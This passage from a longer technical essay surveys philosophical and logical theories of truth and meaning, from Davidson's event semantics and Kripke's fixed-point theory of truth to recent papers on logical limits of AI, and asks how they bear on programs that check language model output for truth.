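Davidson had two replies. First, a theory derives its T-sentences from clauses for single words. A clause that connected "Schnee" with grass would also make "Das ist Schnee" ("that is snow") true of a lawn, but German speakers say it when they point at snow. Second, a T-sentence should hold, like a law of nature, even in circumstances that never occur. If snow were gray and grass still green, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false.

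The second reply doesn't help with mathematics, because theorems are true in all circumstances. It can't be used to distinguish the extreme value theorem from the trivial version with its quantifiers swapped. The first reply does help, because no plausible clauses for "every" and "attains" would lead from the English sentence to the trivial version.

In 1967 Davidson listed constructions for which nobody had a satisfactory recursive clause, including adverbs, counterfactuals, and sentences about causes, probabilities and beliefs.

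Montague, a logician who had studied under Tarski, wrote in 1970 that he saw "no important theoretical difference" between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians. He wrote exact grammars for fragments of English and paired every rule of grammar with a rule of meaning. One obstacle was that English sentences and logical formulas have different parts. "Every student sleeps" consists of "every student" and "sleeps", while ∀x (Student(x) → Sleeps(x)) has no part that corresponds to "every student". Montague solved this by letting each noun phrase stand for a set of properties:

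- "Every student" stands for the properties that all students have.
- "A student" stands for the properties that at least one student has.
- "Anna" stands for the properties that Anna has.

One clause then covers all three. A noun phrase followed by a verb makes a true sentence if and only if the property the verb expresses belongs to the noun phrase's set. So "every student sleeps" is true if and only if sleeping is among the properties all students have, which is also the formula's truth condition.

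Montague's best-known fragment appeared in 1973, after his death. It has 17 grammatical rules and about three dozen basic words, and it allows "John seeks a unicorn" to be true even if there are no unicorns. Linguists have since extended his approach to a large part of English, one construction at a time.

### Adverbs and hidden events

Davidson's treatment of adverbs is a good example of how a missing clause can be found. Davidson (1967), in *The Logical Form of Action Sentences*, discusses this sentence:

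> Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom with a knife at midnight.

"Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom with a knife at midnight" implies that Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom, that he buttered it with a knife, and that he buttered it. An obvious formalization uses a relation with five places, for Jones, the toast, the bathroom, the knife and midnight. "Jones buttered the toast" would then use a different relation, with two places, and nothing in the recursive clauses would connect the two. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had already pointed out this problem. Speakers can also keep adding phrases, such as "by holding it between the toes of his left foot". If every new phrase required a new relation, the vocabulary would be infinite, and Davidson's theory would be impossible.

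His solution is that "buttered" has a hidden place for an event:

> ∃e (Buttered(Jones, the toast, e) ∧ In(e, the bathroom) ∧ With(e, a knife) ∧ At(e, midnight))

An event that satisfies the whole conjunction satisfies each part of it, so all the implications follow from the clauses for ∃ and ∧. "Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom" and "Jones buttered the toast with a knife" don't together imply that he ever buttered it in the bathroom with a knife, since he may have buttered it on two occasions. Their formulas don't imply this either, because each may be true of a different event.

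Many computer logs already have this structure, with a row for each event and a column for each detail. A program can check "the backup ran at midnight on the second server" by looking for a matching row.

Davidson wrote that he dreamed of a theory that would make the step from ordinary language to logical notation "purely mechanical". Even his own example needed some care, because he first removed the adverbs "slowly" and "deliberately" from it.

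"Slowly" causes trouble because it depends on how the event is described. If Susan swims across the Channel in fifteen hours, that is slow for a crossing and fast for a swim. But the crossing and the swim seem to be the same event, which would then be both slow and not slow. "Deliberately" concerns what the person had in mind. Jones may have buttered the toast by accident because he mistook it for his hairbrush. Davidson proposed the form "it was intentional of Jones that Jones buttered the toast", which contains a complete sentence and so belongs with reports of belief.

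Pietroski's *Framing Event Variables* accepts the event analysis but uses it to argue against a truth theory for English. In his example, two chipmunks, Alvin and Theodore, chase each other. Alvin chases Theodore gleefully but not skillfully, while Theodore chases Alvin skillfully but not gleefully. Both reports seem true. If there was only one chase, it was both skillful and not skillful. Otherwise, two chases took place in the same region at the same time, which Pietroski finds very implausible. He concludes that English sentences are not themselves true or false, and that people use them to make judgments that are.

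Two simultaneous chases may be easier to accept than Pietroski thinks. If Alvin lost interest and merely ran away, his chase would end while Theodore's continued. But it is often unclear how many events there are. Davidson left open whether catching a cold, swimming the Hellespont and counting one's blessings are a single event if Jones does all three over exactly the same period. A program can't count the events in such cases without an answer, and ordinary English may not provide one.

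### Constructions that need more than truth values

The event analysis gives sentences with adverbs a structure to which Tarski's existing clauses apply. Other constructions, such as reports of what people believe, are harder to analyze.

In Tarski's clauses, a name contributes only the object it stands for, so replacing it with another name for the same object never changes a truth value. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for Venus as the evening star and the morning star. If Anna doesn't know that they are the same planet, she may believe that Hesperus is visible in the evening without believing that Phosphorus is. The two belief reports differ only in the name, so a clause for "believes that" has to take more into account than the planet.

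Nobody can list all the cases, because infinitely many sentences can follow "believes that" or "said that". Davidson considers several attempts to find a clause for "said that". One treats "Galileo said that the earth moves" as a relation between Galileo and a quoted sentence, but the same sounds can mean different things in different languages. "Empedokles liebt" is German for "Empedocles loves", but it sounds like the English "Empedocles leaped".

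Another attempt allows us to exchange words only if they have the same meaning. Davidson recalls an example by Benson Mates that casts doubt on this too. Nobody doubts that whoever believes that a consulate lasted less than a fortnight believes that it lasted less than a fortnight. But if we replace the last "fortnight" with "period of fourteen days", somebody might doubt the result.

Davidson's own solution divides the report into two sentences: "Galileo said that. The earth moves." The word "that" refers to the speaker's next utterance, and the first sentence is true if something Galileo said has the same content as that utterance. The clause for "said" is now simple because "The earth moves" is a separate sentence.

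But someone still has to decide whether two utterances have the same content. Davidson imagines a man who says "There's a hippopotamus in the refrigerator" and then adds that it is roundish and wrinkled, that it costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. Eventually it becomes more reasonable to report that he said there was an orange in the refrigerator, but no rule determines when. A checker would have the same difficulty with a claim such as "the minister said that costs had fallen".

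The truth of a "because" sentence also depends on more than the truth values of its parts. "The road is closed because the bridge collapsed" can be true while "the road is closed because Paris is in France" is false, even though all the parts of both sentences are true. The same holds for counterfactuals. If Anna never struck the match, the logical "if" makes both "if Anna had struck the match, it would have lit" and "if Anna had struck the match, it would have turned into a frog" true.

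Some apparent failures come from choosing the wrong structure. In "every student will pass unless he is ill", "unless" seems to mean "if not". Read the same way, "no student will pass unless he works" means that no student has the property "if he doesn't work, he will pass". That is false if even one student works, whatever the results, because the logical "if" is true whenever its condition is false. James Higginbotham used such pairs in 1986 to question whether English is compositional. The problem disappears if "unless" limits which students the quantifier covers. The sentences then correctly mean "every student who isn't ill will pass" and "no student who doesn't work will pass".

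No such repair has won general agreement for *generics*, which are general statements without an explicit quantity. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie and others have studied examples like these:

| Sentence | Share of the group with the property | Do speakers accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Ducks lay eggs" | Less than half, since only mature females do | Yes |
| "Ducks are female" | About half | No |
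| "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" | Very few | Yes |
| "Books are paperbacks" | Probably more than half | No |

The generic sentence "Ducks lay eggs" is true and "Ducks are female" is false, although at least as many ducks are female as lay eggs. No rule that requires a minimum share of ducks to have the property can give both results. Some theories refer instead to what is normal for a kind, and others to what is striking or dangerous about it, and a program would need a way to determine these things. Language models often produce generics, such as "Python programs are slow" or "antibiotics cause nausea".

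### The cost of possible worlds

Many philosophers and linguists supply the missing clauses using *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been. The clauses then define truth at a world w and may refer to other worlds. Saul Kripke and Jaakko Hintikka developed clauses for necessity and belief around 1960. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis later did the same for counterfactuals.

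| Sentence | It is true at w if and only if |
|---|---|
| Necessarily, F | F is true at every world that is possible from w |
| Anna believes that F | F is true at every world compatible with what she believes at w |
| If F had been the case, G would have been | G is true at the worlds most similar to w among those where F is true |

These clauses can handle the match example. In the most similar worlds where Anna strikes the match, it is dry and lights, and it doesn't turn into a frog in any of them.

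A machine can evaluate clauses of this kind when the worlds form a finite list, such as the four states of the download program. Nobody has a list of the worlds compatible with Anna's beliefs, and to make one, we would first need to know what she believes.

To evaluate a counterfactual, a program also needs a measure of similarity, which depends on the conversation. Willard Van Orman Quine compared the claim that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in command in the Korean War with the claim that he would have used catapults. Either can sound right, depending on whether the speaker imagines Caesar with modern knowledge or his own.

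The clause for belief also gives wrong results for beliefs about mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is true at every possible world, so it is true at every world compatible with Anna's beliefs. The clause implies that she believes it, even if she has never heard of it. The problem of Hesperus and Phosphorus may return too. Kripke argued that a name stands for the same object at every world, and if he was right, the two names stand for the same object at every world. Philosophers have responded by adding impossible worlds or by giving sentences more finely structured meanings, but this makes the clauses even harder to evaluate.

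Davidson avoided possible worlds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a theory of meaning should stay close to the evidence from which people learn a language, such as what speakers say about objects around them. Ludwig (2017) argues in *Truth-theoretic Semantics and Its Limits* that assigning properties, relations or propositions to expressions is neither necessary nor sufficient for a theory that enables someone to understand every possible utterance. Similarly, a clause that refers to a set of worlds is useful to a checker only if the checker can determine what is true in them.

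### Words that change with the occasion

Tarski's clauses also need a fixed interpretation of the basic words, but "I" refers to a different person with each speaker. Davidson's fairly simple repair makes truth a relation between a sentence, a person and a time, so "I am tired" is true for a person p at a time t if and only if p is tired at t. A program that records who wrote a message and when can apply this clause.

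Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, proposed a more general repair, applying the clauses to single utterances instead of sentences. One person may use "John takes grass" to say that John Smith smokes marijuana, and another to say that John Jones steals lawn material. By the clause for "not", an utterance of "not F" is true if and only if the utterance of F inside it is not true. This works for any utterance once we know what its words refer to. The rule for what "I" refers to is simple, but Field admitted he had no idea how to formulate the rules for "John".

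Charles Travis described a harder case in 1997. Pia's Japanese maple has russet leaves, and she paints them green because she thinks leaves should be that color. "The leaves are green now", she remarks, and this is true. Then a botanist calls, looking for green leaves for a study of their chemistry. If Pia answers "the leaves on my tree are green", her answer is false. The leaves haven't changed between the two remarks, and "green" has its ordinary meaning in both.

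One response is that "green" has a hidden variable, as "buttered" does. Zoltán Szabó suggested in 2001 that the variable stands for the part of the object that has to be green, which could be the painted surface or the leaf underneath. Adding the variable may well restore a compositional clause. But its value depends on what the speaker and listener want to know, and a record of the speaker and the time doesn't contain that information.

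*Vagueness* is a different problem, because a word can lack a sharp boundary even on a single occasion. A man without hair is bald, and one more hair never seems to stop a bald man from being bald. By induction, a man with 100,000 hairs would be bald too. The main theories of vagueness disagree about how to avoid this conclusion:

- Kit Fine and others call a vague sentence true if it is true for every acceptable way of drawing the boundary. "Ben is bald or Ben is not bald" is then true even in a borderline case, although neither half is. This breaks Tarski's clause for "or", by which a true disjunction has a true disjunct.
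- Theories of degrees replace true and false with numbers from 0 to 1. In a common version, "and" takes the lower of two values. If "Ben is bald" has the value 0.5, so does "Ben is bald and Ben is not bald", which many philosophers find absurd.
- Timothy Williamson argued that there is an exact boundary that nobody can know. This preserves all of Tarski's clauses, but a checker would have to abstain near the boundary.

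An author can often remove the vagueness by stipulating a precise meaning, for example by replacing "the server responds quickly" with "the server responds within 200 milliseconds".

Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that we can't stipulate rules for words like "cat" and "gold" that cover every future case. He described a creature that looks and behaves like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size, and a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Our use of "cat" and "gold" doesn't determine whether the words apply here, because nobody had thought of such cases. We can add a rule for each case once it comes up, but other unforeseen cases will always be possible. Waismann called this *open texture*.

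Astronomers met a real example in 2005, when they announced the discovery of Eris, a body about the size of Pluto. The existing use of "planet" did not settle whether Eris was one. In 2006, the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto. Programmers of a checker that used a fixed list of planets would have had to remove Pluto from the list, even though Pluto itself had not changed.

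### Field's objection to the list of basic words

The basic symbols of arithmetic have an interpretation that fits into a few lines. Field asked what Tarski's method achieves if its treatment of basic words is only a list. For German country names, the list would begin like this:

> N denotes x if and only if N is "Frankreich" and x is France, or N is "Deutschland" and x is Germany, or ...

Field compared this with valence in chemistry, a number that represents how an element combines with others. A nineteenth-century chemist could have defined valence by listing +1 for potassium, −2 for sulfur and so on. The list would have been correct, but it would not have explained why potassium has valence +1. That explanation came later, from the structure of atoms. Field argued that Tarski's list likewise doesn't explain why "Deutschland" stands for Germany. If a correct list were enough, one could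 even show that witchcraft is compatible with physics by listing every witch with her victims, as long as witches cast only finitely many spells.

Field concluded that Tarski had reduced truth to the reference of basic words, and that reference still needed its own theory. He thought causal theories, such as Kripke's, offered some hope. They explain a name's reference partly through the chain of speakers who passed the name on.

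Philosophers have replied to Field in several ways. Tarski's main goal was a definition that avoids contradictions and implies every T-sentence, and a list is enough for that. Davidson argued in 1977 that reference needs no separate explanation, because the evidence for a theory of meaning concerns whole sentences. Deflationists think that "'Deutschland' refers to Germany" leaves nothing else to explain, and Field himself defended a version of deflationism in the 1990s.

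The list also causes a practical problem for a checker, whoever is right about explanation. A computer can carry out the operation or comparison behind each basic symbol of arithmetic, but an English list would contain entries like "'green' applies to x if and only if x is green". This is correct, apart from the problems with painted leaves, but it doesn't give a program a test to run.

English also keeps acquiring words. Dictionaries add hundreds of new words and senses every year, and people name new companies, products and files. Field pointed out that a list of what each name denotes has to be revised whenever this happens, just as a list of valences does when chemists make a new element. He proposed a general clause instead, that any name denotes whatever it denotes. This clause remains correct when someone invents a name, but a program can't use it to determine what the name stands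 for. A program can look up the names that are in the list, but the list is never complete.

### Which strings are sentences

Field's general clause covers a new word only if it belongs to an existing grammatical category, but the grammar can change too. Tarski wrote in 1944 that we do not know precisely which expressions of everyday language are sentences. One reason is that new constructions appear. "Because" used to require a complete clause or a phrase with "of", until people began to write "because science" or "because reasons". The American Dialect Society named "because" its 2013 word of the year for this use. A grammar from 2000 would reject these phrases, so a checker built on it would need a new rule for them.

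Asking speakers doesn't settle which strings are English sentences either. Most readers at first reject "the horse raced past the barn fell", although it is grammatical and means that the horse someone raced past the barn fell. Many accept "more people have been to Russia than I have" until they try to say what it means. Dialects also differ. "The car needs washed" is normal in parts of Scotland and the United States but wrong elsewhere.

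This failure is probably the least harmful, because a checker can abstain on whatever its grammar doesn't cover, as Clark and Katz's system does. Language model output widens the gaps in the grammar's coverage, because it mixes sentences with headings, fragments, tables and code.

### Making any language compositional

After all these difficulties, it may be surprising that one can give almost any language a compositional semantics. Wlodek Zadrozny proved a theorem to this effect in 1994. Let m be any function that assigns meanings to expressions, however irregular. There is then another function μ such that, for all expressions s and t, with st for s followed by t,

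> μ(st) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

The new meaning μ(s) is a function. The first equation makes the new meaning of a compound depend only on the new meanings of its parts, as compositionality requires. The second lets us recover the old meaning of s by applying μ(s) to the expression s.

A simpler construction shows why such results are possible. Let the new meaning of each expression be the pair of the expression and its old meaning. "Hesperus" then has the new meaning ("Hesperus", Venus), and "Phosphorus" has ("Phosphorus", Venus). Because these pairs differ, a clause for "believes that" can treat the two names differently. The clause can rebuild the full belief report from the expressions in the pairs and assign it the truth value listed in an infinite table. But to write the table, someone would already have to know the truth value of every belief report.

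Zadrozny concluded that compositionality rules out little unless we also restrict which functions may serve as meanings. Others, including Ali Kazmi, Francis Jeffry Pelletier and Dag Westerståhl, replied that the theorem shows only that the original meanings can be extracted from other values that are compositional, not that the original meanings are compositional themselves. The original function m is compositional if replacing a part with another of the same meaning never changes the meaning of the whole, and many functions fail this test. English fails it too if the meaning of a name is just the object it stands for, because replacing "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus" can change the meaning of a sentence. Davidson's demand for a finite list of clauses also excludes the infinite table.

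### Compositional does not mean computable

The difficulties in this section could support two conclusions. The stronger, that English has no compositional semantics at all, is disputed. Defenders of compositional semantics can point out that by adding events, possible worlds, speakers, times and hidden variables to their theories, linguists have found clauses for many constructions that once seemed hopeless. Critics such as Travis and Pietroski answer that the meaning of a sentence constrains what people can use it to say without determining when it is true. Nobody has completed the linguists' project or shown that it must fail.

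The weaker conclusion, that no compositional semantics for English lets a machine evaluate every sentence, has much better support, and arithmetic is enough to establish it. English can express any sentence of arithmetic, if sometimes clumsily, so a program that correctly evaluated every English sentence would also decide the truth of every arithmetic sentence, which no program can do. Tarski's clauses for arithmetic meet all the conditions of the recursion, so a semantics can be compositional without being computable.

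That argument does not apply to "the leaves are green" or "Anna believes that Hesperus is visible". For these sentences, a program lacks information, such as Anna's beliefs or the purpose of a conversation. Better data can supply some of it, and in a narrow field an author can stipulate the rest, as when a company defines "late delivery" in a contract and records every delivery in a database. Outside such fields, people often judge these sentences correctly without listing any possible worlds, so a program might also be able to judge them without following the clauses. It could still apply Tarski's clauses for "and", "not" and "or" to the results.

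## Sentences about truth and the liar paradox

English also breaks the last of the five conditions, because its word "true" applies to English sentences. A language model may call its own sentences true or false, for example by ending an answer with "everything I said above is true" or beginning a correction with "my second claim was false". Readers understand such sentences easily, but the same usage allows anyone to write "this sentence is false".

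The obvious clause for a checker is that "X is true" is true if and only if X is true. A program that follows this clause checks "everything I said above is true" by evaluating each earlier sentence. If it checks "this sentence is false", it evaluates the same sentence forever. A time limit solves that problem, but a person who reasons with the clause about this sentence has a worse one, because the reasoning leads to a contradiction.

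### Tarski's derivation of the contradiction

In 1944, Tarski derived the contradiction from a sentence about a line in his own paper. Suppose instead that the third sentence of a model's answer, s, is "The third sentence of this answer is not true".

1. By its T-sentence, s is true if and only if the third sentence of this answer is not true.
2. The third sentence of this answer is s, as anyone can confirm by counting.
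3. So s is true if and only if s is not true.

Tarski found three assumptions behind the argument:

- The language is *semantically closed*. It has names for its own sentences and a word "true" that applies to them, and its speakers can assert all the T-sentences.
- The ordinary laws of logic hold.
- Speakers can state and assert the fact in step 2.

The argument works without the assumption about step 2, because the diagonal lemma produces a similar sentence from arithmetic alone. That leaves a choice between giving up semantic closure and changing logic. Tarski gave up semantic closure, and he thought science would lose nothing essential, since a scientific language doesn't need to be semantically closed.

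English seems to meet all three assumptions, which would make it inconsistent, but Tarski did not conclude that it is. Whether a language is consistent depends on which sentences its speakers may assert, and everyday language has no exact rules about that. He wrote that the problem of consistency therefore has "no exact meaning" for everyday language. He would only guess that an exactly specified language as close as possible to English would be inconsistent.

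### A hierarchy of truth predicates

Tarski's solution replaces "true" with a series of predicates. "True₁" can apply only to sentences that contain no truth predicate, "true₂" can also apply to sentences containing "true₁", and so on. The liar sentence becomes "this sentence is not true₁". It contains "true₁", so that predicate cannot apply to it, and it is not true₁. It is therefore true₂, and no contradiction follows.

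A checker can often add the subscripts itself. For "everything I said above is true", it finds the highest subscript in the earlier sentences and uses the next one. This fails when two texts refer to each other. Suppose model A outputs "7 is prime" and "everything model B wrote is false", while model B outputs only "everything model A wrote is false". Each general claim would need a higher subscript than the other, even though both have clear truth values. B's claim is false because 7 is prime, so A's claim about B is true.

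Most philosophers reject the hierarchy as an account of the ordinary word "true", which has no subscripts. Michael Glanzberg and others have defended hierarchical theories in recent years, and Kashtan (2017), in *An Observation about Truth*, defends Tarski's own. Kashtan mainly addresses the objection that a separate definition for each language leaves no single concept of truth. He replies that Convention T, Tarski's test for definitions of truth, unites these definitions. Stating the test for all languages at once seems to require a universal language, which the liar paradox rules out. Kashtan therefore develops a form of generality modeled on words like "I", which would let the test apply to every language without a universal one. He largely sets aside the objection about ordinary language, which is the one that matters for a checker of ordinary text.

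### Kripke's construction

Saul Kripke kept a single truth predicate and gave up the assumption that every sentence is true or false. In *Outline of a theory of truth* (1975), he started with every sentence about truth undecided and assigned values in rounds. In the best-known version, "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, and false only if both parts are false. "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false. "Not A" has no value if A has none. "X is true" gets the value X had in the previous round.

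Here is how the rounds go for four sentences, where a dash means "no value yet":

| Sentence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "17 × 23 = 391" | true | true | true | true |
| 2. "Sentence 1 is true" | – | true | true | true |
| 3. "Sentence 2 is true or sentence 4 is true" | – | – | true | true |
| 4. "Sentence 4 is false" | – | – | – | – |

Sentence 3 becomes true in round 3 although sentence 4 has no value, because one true part is enough to make it true. Sentence 4, the liar, never gets a value because it would need to have one already. Round 4 changes nothing, so the process has reached a fixed point, as do the stages that define a loop in a program. A sentence never loses its value once it has one, so a list of n sentences needs at most n rounds. Three rounds also settle the claims of models A and B, without any subscripts.

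A sentence is *grounded* if it gets a value in this way. "This sentence is true" is ungrounded but harmless. Either value would be consistent, and some larger fixed points give it one. The liar is *paradoxical*, meaning that no fixed point gives it a value.

For arithmetic with a truth predicate, finitely many rounds are not enough. If we put "it is true that" in front of 0 = 0 n times, the result gets its value in round n + 1. The sentence "all of these sentences are true" must wait until after every finite round. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) describes the process with an operator Φ. For a set X of sentences already counted as true, Φ(X) is the set of sentences that the rules then make true. The process starts with Φ(∅), and each later stage applies Φ to everything collected so far:

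> I₀ = Φ(∅), and I_β = Φ(the union of all I_α with α < β),

where β can be infinite. It ends with the smallest set X for which Φ(X) = X. No program can compute this set, which is even more complex than the set of true sentences of arithmetic.

Kripke's solution weakens logic so much that even "if the liar is true, then the liar is true" has no truth value, as *Supervaluations, truth, and intuitionistic logic* (2025) points out. *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) discusses a remedy that Kripke also suggested, which is to count a sentence as true if it holds under every acceptable way of filling in the missing truth values. "The liar or its negation" is then true although neither part is, which violates Tarski's clause for "or", as happens with vague words.

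Kripke's theory also has no way to state within the language that the liar is not true. "Sentence 4 is not true" has no value, so we can state this fact only in a metalanguage. This is a serious limitation for a theory of English, but it matters less for a checker, which can abstain on sentence 4 without asserting anything about it.

### Negation and truth iteration

Another approach is to write axioms for a truth predicate that applies to its own language, which gives a *type-free* theory. Accepting as many T-sentences as possible without contradiction does not settle which ones to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vann McGee showed in 1992 that there are uncountably many maximal consistent sets of T-sentences, and that many of them prove false statements about numbers.

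Logicians therefore look for general laws, and two are especially natural:

- Negation: "not A" is true if and only if A is not true.
- Truth iteration: "A is true" is true if and only if A is true.

Unfortunately, they contradict each other. Let λ be the sentence "λ is not true".

1. λ is true if and only if "λ is not true" is true, because these are the same sentence.
2. By the negation law, this holds if and only if "λ is true" is not true.
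3. By truth iteration, this holds if and only if λ is not true.

The theory FS, by Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard, keeps the negation law. It replaces truth iteration with two rules: anyone who has proved A may infer "A is true", and anyone who has proved "A is true" may infer A. All its theorems about numbers are correct. But for some formula F that contains "true", it proves F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, and also that F fails for some number.

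The theory KF, named after Kripke and Solomon Feferman, keeps truth iteration and drops the negation law. It describes Kripke's fixed points, but its own logic is classical, so it proves "the liar or its negation". If we add an axiom that no sentence and its negation are both true, KF also proves that this disjunction is not true.

Kentaro Fujimoto and Volker Halbach proposed a compromise called CD, which keeps the negation law for all sentences but limits truth iteration to *determinate* ones. For example, "A and B" is determinate if both parts are, or if one part is determinate and false. The liar is not determinate, since otherwise the three steps above would give a contradiction. CD proves the same arithmetic as KF. Wcisło (2024), in *Classical determinate truth without induction*, showed that CD is conservative over PA if induction applies only to formulas of arithmetic. CD suggests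 that a checker should evaluate "X is true" only after establishing that X is determinate. The checker could then give a verdict on "Everything I said above is true" if the earlier sentences are ordinary arithmetic, but not on the liar.

Weaver (2025), in *Truth and meaningfulness*, restricts the T-sentences themselves. He argues that they apply only to meaningful sentences, and that a sentence which refers to its own truth may not be meaningful. Meaningless sentences count as not true. This leads to a dilemma about the liar:

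- If the liar is meaningful, its T-sentence holds, and we can prove that 0 = 1.
- If the liar is meaningless, it is not true. We can then assert that it is not true, which is the liar itself. But whatever we can assert is meaningful, so this is a contradiction.

So the liar is not meaningless. In ordinary logic it would follow that the liar is meaningful, but Weaver uses *intuitionistic logic*, in which "not not A" does not imply A. Whether the liar is meaningful therefore remains open, and in his view it makes no sense to ask whether it is true until that is settled. *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) proves his rules consistent. Strangely, though, the rules imply that we cannot rule out a rationally compelling proof of 0 = 1.

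Weaver's system guarantees that grounded sentences have a meaning, but his definition of "grounded" is stricter than Kripke's. He counts "A or B" as grounded only if both parts are, so sentence 3 in the table does not count. A checker that followed Weaver would abstain on it, while one that followed Kripke would return "true".

### What the theorems imply about AI

A sound checker never returns "true" for the sentence "this checker will never return 'true' for this sentence", because doing so would make the sentence false. The sentence is therefore true, and the checker misses it. A different checker can return "true" for it. So although every sound checker misses some truths, it does not follow that there is a truth every checker misses.

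Several papers from 2026 apply the theorems of Gödel, Tarski and Löb to AI. Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, treats the reasoning part of an AI system as a consistent formal theory that contains arithmetic. If that is right, the system cannot define truth for its whole language within that language. Majumdar also concludes that every such system leaves some logical tasks unsolved, but the proof uses only an undecidable sentence of the kind Barkley Rosser constructed in 1936, not Tarski's theorem. Consistency is also a doubtful assumption for a language model, which may assert a sentence in one conversation and deny it in the next.

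*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses a Tarski-style argument to conclude that no sound theory has a formula defining artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the proof, a machine searches for either a proof or a disproof that a given agent is an AGI. The search is guaranteed to end only if the theory settles every case. The argument therefore shows at most that no sound theory settles every case, which is weaker than undefinability. For example, arithmetic can define which programs stop, although no theory of this kind settles every case.

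*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) combines Rice's theorem with Gödel's to conclude that no algorithm can decide safety for every program, and that any adequate framework leaves some true safety properties unprovable. The safety of a particular system may still be provable. Engineers can choose to build programs they are able to verify, as the developers of seL4 did.

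Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, goes furthest, extending the limits to legal systems and economic models. Buono's central claim is that no sufficiently expressive finite system can produce the theorem that it has limits of its own. PA is a counterexample, since it proves that if PA is consistent, it leaves some sentence undecided. Buono also treats derivability as decidable because a program can list all derivations, but such a list can only confirm that a statement is derivable, not rule it out.

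Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that PA can prove its own consistency and that logic does not prevent an AI system from verifying itself. His method takes any PA proof and finds the complexity of its most complex formula. It then uses the partial truth predicate for that level to show that every line is true, so the last line is not 0 = 1. PA proves that this method works for every proof, and therefore proves "for every x, PA proves that x is not a proof of 0 = 1". But it does not prove the usual statement of consistency, "for every x, x is not a proof of 0 = 1".

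Artemov considers the usual statement too strong, because in nonstandard models x can be infinitely large. His result is of little use to a checker, because a program can confirm that a particular proof does not end in 0 = 1 just by reading the last line. Artemov also describes a trivial method that satisfies the same formal condition, even for an inconsistent theory. He excludes it by also requiring a genuine informal argument, so the formal result alone cannot reassure anyone who doubts PA.

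### Recognizing ungrounded sentences

Apart from gaps in the grammar, the liar paradox is probably the least troublesome way English breaks the five conditions in practice. Ungrounded sentences are rare outside discussions of paradoxes, and a checker can abstain on them, but it cannot always recognize them from their wording. For example, "The last line of the log is false" is an ordinary claim unless it is itself the last line of the log, in which case it is ungrounded.

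Kripke's example was a statement by Jones that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Normally one could check this by counting. But suppose that this is Jones's only statement about Watergate, that Nixon said everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and that Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false. Jones's statement is then paradoxical, although neither man's statement is odd in itself.

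A checker therefore has to look up which sentences a claim refers to before it runs Kripke's rounds. This is easy for a claim about a stored conversation, but impossible for "everything in tomorrow's report will be true" until the report is written.

A small change in wording can determine whether a sentence refers to itself. "Everything I said above is true" refers only to earlier sentences. It is false if any of them is false, and the checker can return "true" only if it has confirmed them all, so a single abstention prevents that verdict. "Everything in this answer is true" also refers to itself, so it is ungrounded if all the other sentences are true, even though most readers would accept it.

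Some circular statements have only one consistent solution. *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026) gives an example with three statements: A is "B is true", B is "C is false", and C is "A is false and B is true". Kripke's rounds give none of them a value. But if we try all eight combinations of true and false, only one is consistent: A and B are true and C is false. A checker could report this solution, as long as it did not attribute it to Kripke's method.

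Bae tested four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on 56 circular systems of this kind. The models wrongly called these systems inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than versions with the same solutions but no circular references. Rewriting the systems as logical constraints without the word "true" made this mistake much rarer but reduced the models' overall accuracy from 32% to 18%. Bae therefore suggests giving the constraints to an external solver.

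## Using a language model to judge the simplest claims

The clause "'green' applies to x if and only if x is green" doesn't give a program a test to run, but a language model can usually judge whether particular leaves are green. A program can therefore apply Tarski's clauses for "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers, and use a language model to judge the simplest claims, which logicians call *atomic*. To check "Valium is a sedative and aspirin is not addictive", the program has the model judge whether Valium is a sedative and whether aspirin is addictive. It accepts the sentence if the model answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

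For arithmetic, the clauses led to T-sentences. Here they lead to something else:

> The program accepts "Valium is a sedative and aspirin is not addictive" if and only if the model answers "yes" to "Is Valium a sedative?" and "no" to "Is aspirin addictive?"

The right side is about a model's answers rather than drugs, so this is not a T-sentence. The program checks whether a sentence agrees with the model's verdicts on its parts, which is the same as truth only if those verdicts are correct. The clauses can still catch contradictions when a verdict is wrong. If a text claims in one paragraph that aspirin is addictive and denies it in another, the program rejects the text whichever answer the model gives, as long as the program uses the same answer both times.

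### Asking for verification and refutation separately

A yes-or-no question forces the model to choose even when it has no evidence, or evidence on both sides. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two questions for each atomic claim: whether the model can verify it, and whether the model can refute it. The last column shows how often each of the four possible results occurred when three large models judged answers, half of them correct, to short factual questions.

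| Verified? | Refuted? | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | 23% |
| No | Yes | False | 36% |
| Yes | Yes | Conflicting evidence | 31% |
| No | No | No evidence either way | 11% |

The program sends each question to the language model several times and permanently stores the majority answer. Without a stored answer, the model might label a claim true at one point and false at another, and "A and not A" could come out true. However, if the majority answer is wrong, the mistake is permanent too.

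Tarski's clauses then apply twice, once for verification and once for refutation. "A and B" counts as verified if both parts are verified, and as refuted if at least one part is refuted. "Not A" swaps the two results for A, so it counts as verified only if the model refuted A, not if the model merely failed to find evidence for A.

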